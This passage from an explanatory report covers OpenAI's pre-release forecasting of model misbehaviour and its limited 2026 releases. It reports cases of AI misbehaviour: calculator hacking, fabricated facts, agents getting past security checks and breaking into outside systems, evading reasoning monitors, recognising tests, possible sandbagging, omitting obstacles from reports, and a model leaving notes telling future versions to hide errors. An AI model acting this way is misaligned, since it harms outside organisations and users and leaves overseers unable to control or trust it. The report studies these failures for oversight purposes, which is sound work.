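The simulation scored better (lower) in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. Before the team found a transcription error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, p was 0.20, which was not clear evidence that the simulation was better either.

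The forecast for fabricated facts worsened the simulation's average score most, followed by the forecast for calculator hacking. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which a model uses its browser tool to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 21, the largest error in any category. Over a billion replies, the difference would be 335,000 cases.

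Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so predictions that assumed no change were hard to improve on. The simulation's estimate was closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The simulation predicted almost exactly that lying about tools would triple, but it did not predict the sharp rise in emotional reliance.

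In six of nine categories, the simulation did better than rates estimated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this result as confirmation because it had corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Finding misbehaviour nobody expected

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new type of misbehaviour that the team knew of in ChatGPT during the period. A later reconstruction showed that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release, even though GPT-5's conversations contained no examples of it.

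The audit of real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The team concluded that any new type occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases, and very probably at least ten. The team's conclusion assumes that the audit detects every type of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this so far is that it detected calculator hacking, which was unusually common.

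### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated setting differs from ChatGPT, or because people have different conversations with the new model. The team separated these by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations as well as in GPT-5.2's. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) its rate in real use. Then:

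$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first fraction measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the artificial setting. In an invented example, the real rate is 30, the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and the simulation on GPT-5.2's gives 12. The artificial setting reduces the estimate to a third of the real rate. Using the older conversations raises the estimate by a fifth, which offsets a little of that error.

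In the real results, flaws in the copy of ChatGPT's setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since fixed. If they are right, the calculator-hacking forecast failed mostly for an engineering reason, and later forecasts should be more accurate.

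For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour also varied more from week to week with the same model than it did between one model and the next. Not all of this variation comes from users, because OpenAI changes the system prompt and other settings while a model is in use. Still, it suggests that predictions should be based on conversations from the most recent weeks. The team's GPT-5.2 sample covered about seven weeks and ended on 31 January, more than a month before GPT-5.4's release.

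The comparison with real use can't reveal every error, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses a subtle kind of lie both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate although both rates are too low. Graders also need the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, to identify some categories. For instance, a grader counts a claim as a fabricated fact when the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. If later models write down less of their reasoning, or learn to disguise it, such lies will become harder to count.

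The simulation also stops after one reply. The team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but this test was only preliminary. Longer simulations seem likely to help predict how often a model encourages emotional reliance, because in the forecast GPT-5.4 continued conversations whose tone GPT-5.2 had already set, whereas in real use it could shape them from the start.

### Whether a model can recognise the test

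Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only under test will look safer than it is. OpenAI has written that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It can also grow during training. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experimental model whose evaluation awareness rose from 2% early in a reinforcement learning run to 20.6% late in the same run.

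Williams and colleagues compared ordinary tests, simulated conversations and real ones in three ways. They had GPT-5.2 classify each conversation as a test or real use, and searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment. They also looked for metagaming, which means reasoning about how overseers will watch or grade the model.

| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
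|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. Ordinary tests were easy to spot because many looked like exam questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests often involved schoolwork or people trying out what the model could do.

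In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model continues conversations containing its predecessor's replies. The new model might recognise the difference in style and suspect a test, a possibility the experiment did not check. The experiment also does not show that a stronger model would be fooled as easily as GPT-5.2.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

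Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. In one task, the agent may read files, run programs and send requests over the internet hundreds of times, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. OpenAI can't safely connect an unreleased model to live systems to see whether it damages them, and the files may have changed since the original task.

The team therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools. If the agent asks to list the files in a folder, the imitator can run the command in a private copy of the code from the day of the original conversation. If the agent queries an internal service, the imitator can look up the service's responses to similar requests, or read from the service without changing anything. It also has access to the original session, so it can reproduce a connection failure that occurred there.

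The team tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, its coding agent. A version of GPT-5.4 was shown one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time with a basic imitator and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all the extra information, about what it would get by guessing. Misbehaviour rates in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions were also close to the real ones.

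The result is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 both produced the imitations and judged them, so it may have failed to detect its own mistakes. The team also used only sessions for which it had a complete copy of the code.

OpenAI used the method to predict that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of internal coding work. It has since continued to simulate agents' work. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

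### Forecasts by outside auditors

Outsiders can replay public conversations, though not OpenAI's private ones. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. The OpenAI team had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use.

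Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but still wrong in more than a third of cases.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat predicted misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks much less well. In the six categories most relevant to such work, errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. This is to be expected, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

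Auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and made concealed uncertainty especially hard to measure. Outsiders can still use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that Anthropic's Petri had also ranked, the two rankings were nearly the same. Petri uses invented scenarios to look for serious misalignment. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the rankings agree because WildChat picks up signs of serious problems or because ordinary faults, such as overconfidence, drive both.

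### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose a model causes a catastrophe once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a random sample of one million contains at least one case is:

$$1-\left(1-10^{-7}\right)^{10^6}\approx1-e^{-0.1}\approx9.5\%$$

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one case. If people then had a billion conversations with the model, the failure would occur about 100 times. OpenAI doesn't expect its present method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

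One alternative is to study how close the model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed such a method at Anthropic. They estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce a bad reply, even if no bad reply has appeared yet. They then look at the riskiest prompts and extrapolate to a larger number. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n:

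$$-\log Q(n)=A\,n^{-k}$$

The constants A and k come from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by two-thirds.

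| One prompt in | Chance of a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who tested a thousand prompts once each would probably see no failure, but the forecast is that at least one prompt among 100,000 will cause a failure fairly often.

To check the method, the team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The method underestimated the risk, which is the worse mistake for safety, in 34% of cases,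 compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution.

Measuring these small probabilities directly can take thousands of replies per prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by making a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They alter its internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the change:

$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

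Here k is the number of replies sampled from the unsafe copy. For each reply x, p is its probability under the original model, q is its probability under the copy, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose 100 of 500 replies are harmful, and the copy was 1,000 times more likely than the original to write each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as a thousandth of a case, so the original's estimated rate of harmful replies is 0.1 divided by 500, or two in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original would probably have produced no harmful ones.

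On the models Angell and colleagues tested, this method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling. It can still underestimate the risk if the unsafe copy rarely writes a kind of harmful reply that the original model occasionally writes. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a prompt's risk by several powers of ten, so a careful estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

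### New abilities and new uses

All these methods rely on the test prompts resembling the ones people will send. Jones and colleagues studied larger numbers of prompts, but not different kinds. The GPT-5-series forecasts covered a modest change, from one chat model to a similar one a few months later. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would work if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

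People's old requests reflect the old model's limits. Someone who knows that ChatGPT can't reorganise a company's accounts overnight doesn't ask it to. When a new model can do this, people start asking, and the model can fail in ways that no old conversation could trigger. Suppose the new model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 familiar conversations but in 1 of every 100 conversations of a new kind. If the new kind makes up 2% of use, the overall rate is about 30 per 100,000. A forecast from old traffic will be about 10 per 100,000, and replaying more of that traffic will not correct it.

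People who want to misuse a model change their methods when old ones stop working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures the company's existing tests had missed.

A developer can reduce the problem by writing tests for the new ability, or by letting a small group use it first and replaying their conversations, though the group's requests may still differ from the public's.

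OpenAI has also used models to search real conversations for failures that appear only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes looking for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to remove cells or whole rows. The model chose whole rows without warning the user, who then reported that all their data had gone. A simulation would have stopped when the model wrote the macro, before anyone ran it. Once staff know about such a case, they can add a grader for it and replay similar requests with the next model.

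## Limited and internal release of frontier models in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic limited some of their strongest models to a few users at first, and OpenAI cancelled one release altogether. OpenAI's original argument for learning by release depended on early mistakes doing fairly little harm. If a chatbot writes a macro that deletes too many rows, one user loses some data and the developer gets a new test. But the first serious mistake by an agent that can work alone for days or break into well-protected computers may harm people who never chose to use it.

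### Staff use of a long-running model

In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI staff used a general-purpose model built to work on a problem for very long periods without help. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI reported that July that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one experiment, staff told an unreleased OpenAI model to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were for entrants to publish their results, and it followed those instead, getting past a restriction on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other people had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited the model's method, including one by a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another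 company was testing.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and told the user what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable on its own, and OpenAI's controls mostly checked one step at a time.

OpenAI paused access and built tests from the incidents. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor followed the whole session and could pause it until the user checked what was happening.

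Staff then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored other computers on the company's network without a good reason. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

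The episode is good evidence that staff use can reveal faults that a developer's tests miss, but weaker evidence that retraining fixed them. OpenAI changed the model, the monitoring and the user's controls together, and it doesn't give the number of tasks replayed or the share of misbehaviour caught. It also acknowledges that the model may not repeat the same behaviour, so a replay can be free of misbehaviour by chance.

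That summer, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing also reached the systems of outside organisations, as Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*.

### Restricted, staged and cancelled releases

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose abilities had exceeded what METR's tasks could measure. OpenAI wanted to release its GPT-5.6 models broadly, but at the US government's request it began in June with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI identified the partners to the government, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). In July, it released the largest of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, more widely.

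OpenAI separated GPT-6 Astra from its most dangerous skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

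On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "over the coming days", according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. The company had some reason to be cautious about its other customers. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still got past its refusals, leaving other safeguards to stop it.

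A first stage lasting a few days can reveal a broken feature, such as the router that failed on GPT-5's first day. It is too short to reveal many of the faults that worried OpenAI in the long-running model, which appeared as people gave it long and varied work. So for Astra's general abilities, most of the protection had to come from tests and monitoring. Limiting access to a small group was a more serious restriction on its cyber skills, because OpenAI set no date for giving those to everyone.

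One of the tests came from the summer's incidents. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cyber evaluation in which its agents had broken into another company's systems and added honeypots, tempting targets that the model had no permission to touch. Without the safeguards used in public products, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the honeypots in 56% of runs, while Astra, from the generation after the models in the incident, never did.

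That result is less reassuring because Astra also became harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counted as better alignment could be a warning sign, because a model would also leave a honeypot alone if it recognised it as one. But awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they would be judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

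In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and for telling users what work it had done. She said the bar was extremely high for models shipped to users (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Irish Times, 2026).

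The cancelled model may still shape later ones. OpenAI planned to keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning for use in later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. In that case, only feedback from staff and testers would carry over to the successor, and its first public users will not have used the version that failed.

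OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. It again rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, and Astra was its first publicly released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. According to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI limited the version that refused fewer cyber requests to a smaller group than before, approved separately.

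On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. It showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also left known obstacles out of its reports more often, which is close to one of the faults Jain had described in GPT-6.1 Astra. She gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell by how much the new model cleared it.

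OpenAI's tests suggested that the new model had made little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, but a company called Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed on them. The results don't establish this, because the tests also covered different skills, which could also explain the difference. A developer deciding who gets access to the model would still want to know which result to believe.

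The rollout for everyday chat was slower. Paying subscribers began to get a chat version on 23 November, Mynavi News reported in *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026). OpenAI gave no date for people on its free plan or Go, a cheaper plan, according to *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026).

### What a small release can teach

A small release limits the harm a fault can do before someone stops it. If a fault affects one session in 10,000 and staff need three days to notice it and pause the model, about three more sessions will go wrong in that time at 10,000 sessions a day, compared with about 3,000 at 10 million a day.

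However, rarer faults stay hidden in the small release, which would take nearly three years on average to produce one case of a fault that affects one session in 10 million. OpenAI accepts that rare failures may need prolonged observation. A developer that moves to a wide release after two weeks without a detected fault has learned that the model has no common faults of the kinds its monitors can detect.

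Expert users help because they recognise mistakes that others would miss. In one case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent also disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. A researcher who knows what the alerts are for can spot this mistake at once, but someone using an agent to run a small shop might never find out.

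But people at AI companies and their business partners use models for unusual work. OpenAI warns that its internal use reflects its researchers' habits and may not predict behaviour elsewhere. A trial among software engineers would probably not have included the people who had mental health crises while talking to GPT-4o. The expert testers of the April 2025 update also could not have learned from one another how the updated model would affect an isolated person who talked to it every night.

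Safeguards also reduce what developers can learn from a trial. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through a suspicious task, nobody learns whether the agent would have done damage or corrected itself. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its internal evidence. It can recover some of the missing information by letting the agent continue in a simulation, provided the agent doesn't notice the switch.

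The number of users can also be a poor guide to a model's danger. OpenAI's internal agents sometimes have substantial access to its tools, computing power and infrastructure, more than a customer would give a chatbot. One agent with that access can do harm that a million people making harmless requests could not. The agents that reached outside systems in the summer were being tested and had no customers. For such models, the developer has to limit what the agent can reach as well as who can use it.

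OpenAI's monitoring system did not cover everything its internal agents did. METR estimated that the system could cover only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong, as CNA reports in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The estimate is for coverage on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system.

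### When outsiders find out

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and it therefore treated internal use as a major source of risk in its own right. Rules and reports tied to public launches start too late for this stage, because staff may have used a model for months before its system card appears.

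One remedy is to inspect a company at regular intervals, whether or not it is about to release anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach with four developers. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored AI. The developers approved which private details METR could publish.

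METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then tried working inside OpenAI, where each had one researcher from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI. OpenAI says it has fixed these in its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while only a broad summary became public, in late October, more than two months after the visit. The evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

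In September, Altman promised to give outside assessors access similar to that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
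| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's staff will look for attempts by a model to weaken the controls on its future versions, a possible influence of one model on the next that earlier methods hardly considered. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

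Assessors can see some training data, source code and monitoring records, which is much more access than someone gets by testing a finished model from outside, but less than an employee has. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company shouldn't have so much say over its own investigation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the article criticises come from the announcements. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls asking colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over access that Altman had promised in public.

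The short visits also left little time for people to check the evidence themselves. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers had six days on site over three visits. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's four months should allow people to do more of the checking. Apollo also has better publication terms than the summer pilot offered. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions.

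Mowshowitz calls the four engagements reasonable first steps but notes that none is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Checking this would require looking at how managers made decisions, including what staff told them before a launch. Outsiders lacked this information about the flattering GPT-4o update.

### Two readings of the year

In July, OpenAI cited the long-running model as support for iterative deployment, arguing that starting with limited access had let it find and address gaps before expanding use. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra fits the same account, since OpenAI stopped the release because of the model's faults before they could reach customers. In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, as The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier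 AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it set teams of agents to look for weaknesses in their own restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI then fixed, as well as one in Brotli, a compression tool that much web software uses.

The opposing case is that testing had itself become a source of harm, even without a public release. A limited release protects customers, but most of the people affected in the summer were not customers. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and had apologised to Australia for a June breach of government websites.

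One of the critics' strongest points comes from OpenAI, which tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that those on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The agents in the evaluation therefore had weaker safeguards than the models OpenAI was selling. Testers can have good reason to remove safeguards, which hide what a model would otherwise do, but the test environment then has to provide the missing protection.

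In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and describing the failures openly. He thinks iterative deployment can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. He worries that if they only patch the latest symptom, the model may remain willing to ignore restrictions while getting better at doing so unnoticed. OpenAI's work on remembering instructions looks like an attempt to fix a cause, but a monitor that pauses suspicious sessions leaves the cause in place.

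The known facts support OpenAI's view that limited use revealed important faults, and the company acted on them. They also support its critics' view that the faults were found too late for the outside organisations.

### What evidence would help decide

The simplest evidence of whether the internal stage worked as intended would be a dated list of serious incidents showing when each began, who noticed it and when the people affected were told. If OpenAI's monitors caught most of them within minutes, the stage was working much as intended. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations during a broad review it began after the July break-in, which suggests its monitors had missed at least some of the activity at the time.

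Incident counts can mislead because better monitoring catches a larger share of incidents. Suppose agents cause 40 incidents in a million hours of testing, and monitors catch 20. A year later, safer agents cause 25 in the same number of hours, and better monitors catch 24. The recorded number has risen by a fifth, although the true number has fallen by more than a third. To interpret the record, outsiders would need the hours of use and an estimate of how many incidents the monitors miss. Planted test incidents could provide that estimate.

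To test Mowshowitz's worry, a developer could sort past failures by type and train the next model on only half of them. If the model also improves on the other half, training has probably changed something general, but if it improves only on the types it was trained on, new kinds of failure are likely to keep appearing. OpenAI reported in July that doing better on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, but did not say how far this extended to unfamiliar failures.

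The ban on internet access since October allows another comparison. If training and testing in closed environments reveal as many faults as before, OpenAI learned little from the earlier exposure of other people's systems that it couldn't have learned more safely. If important faults begin to appear only after release, closed testing is missing faults that emerge through contact with the outside world. The models have also changed since October, so a fair comparison would run the same model on the same tasks in both a closed environment and a carefully limited open one.

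Outside assessors could supply some of this evidence. Apollo will examine, among other claims, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but its four-month examination can't end before mid-March 2027. Transluce plans a second assessment early that year, with information about how test results affect release decisions. That information might help explain why OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.
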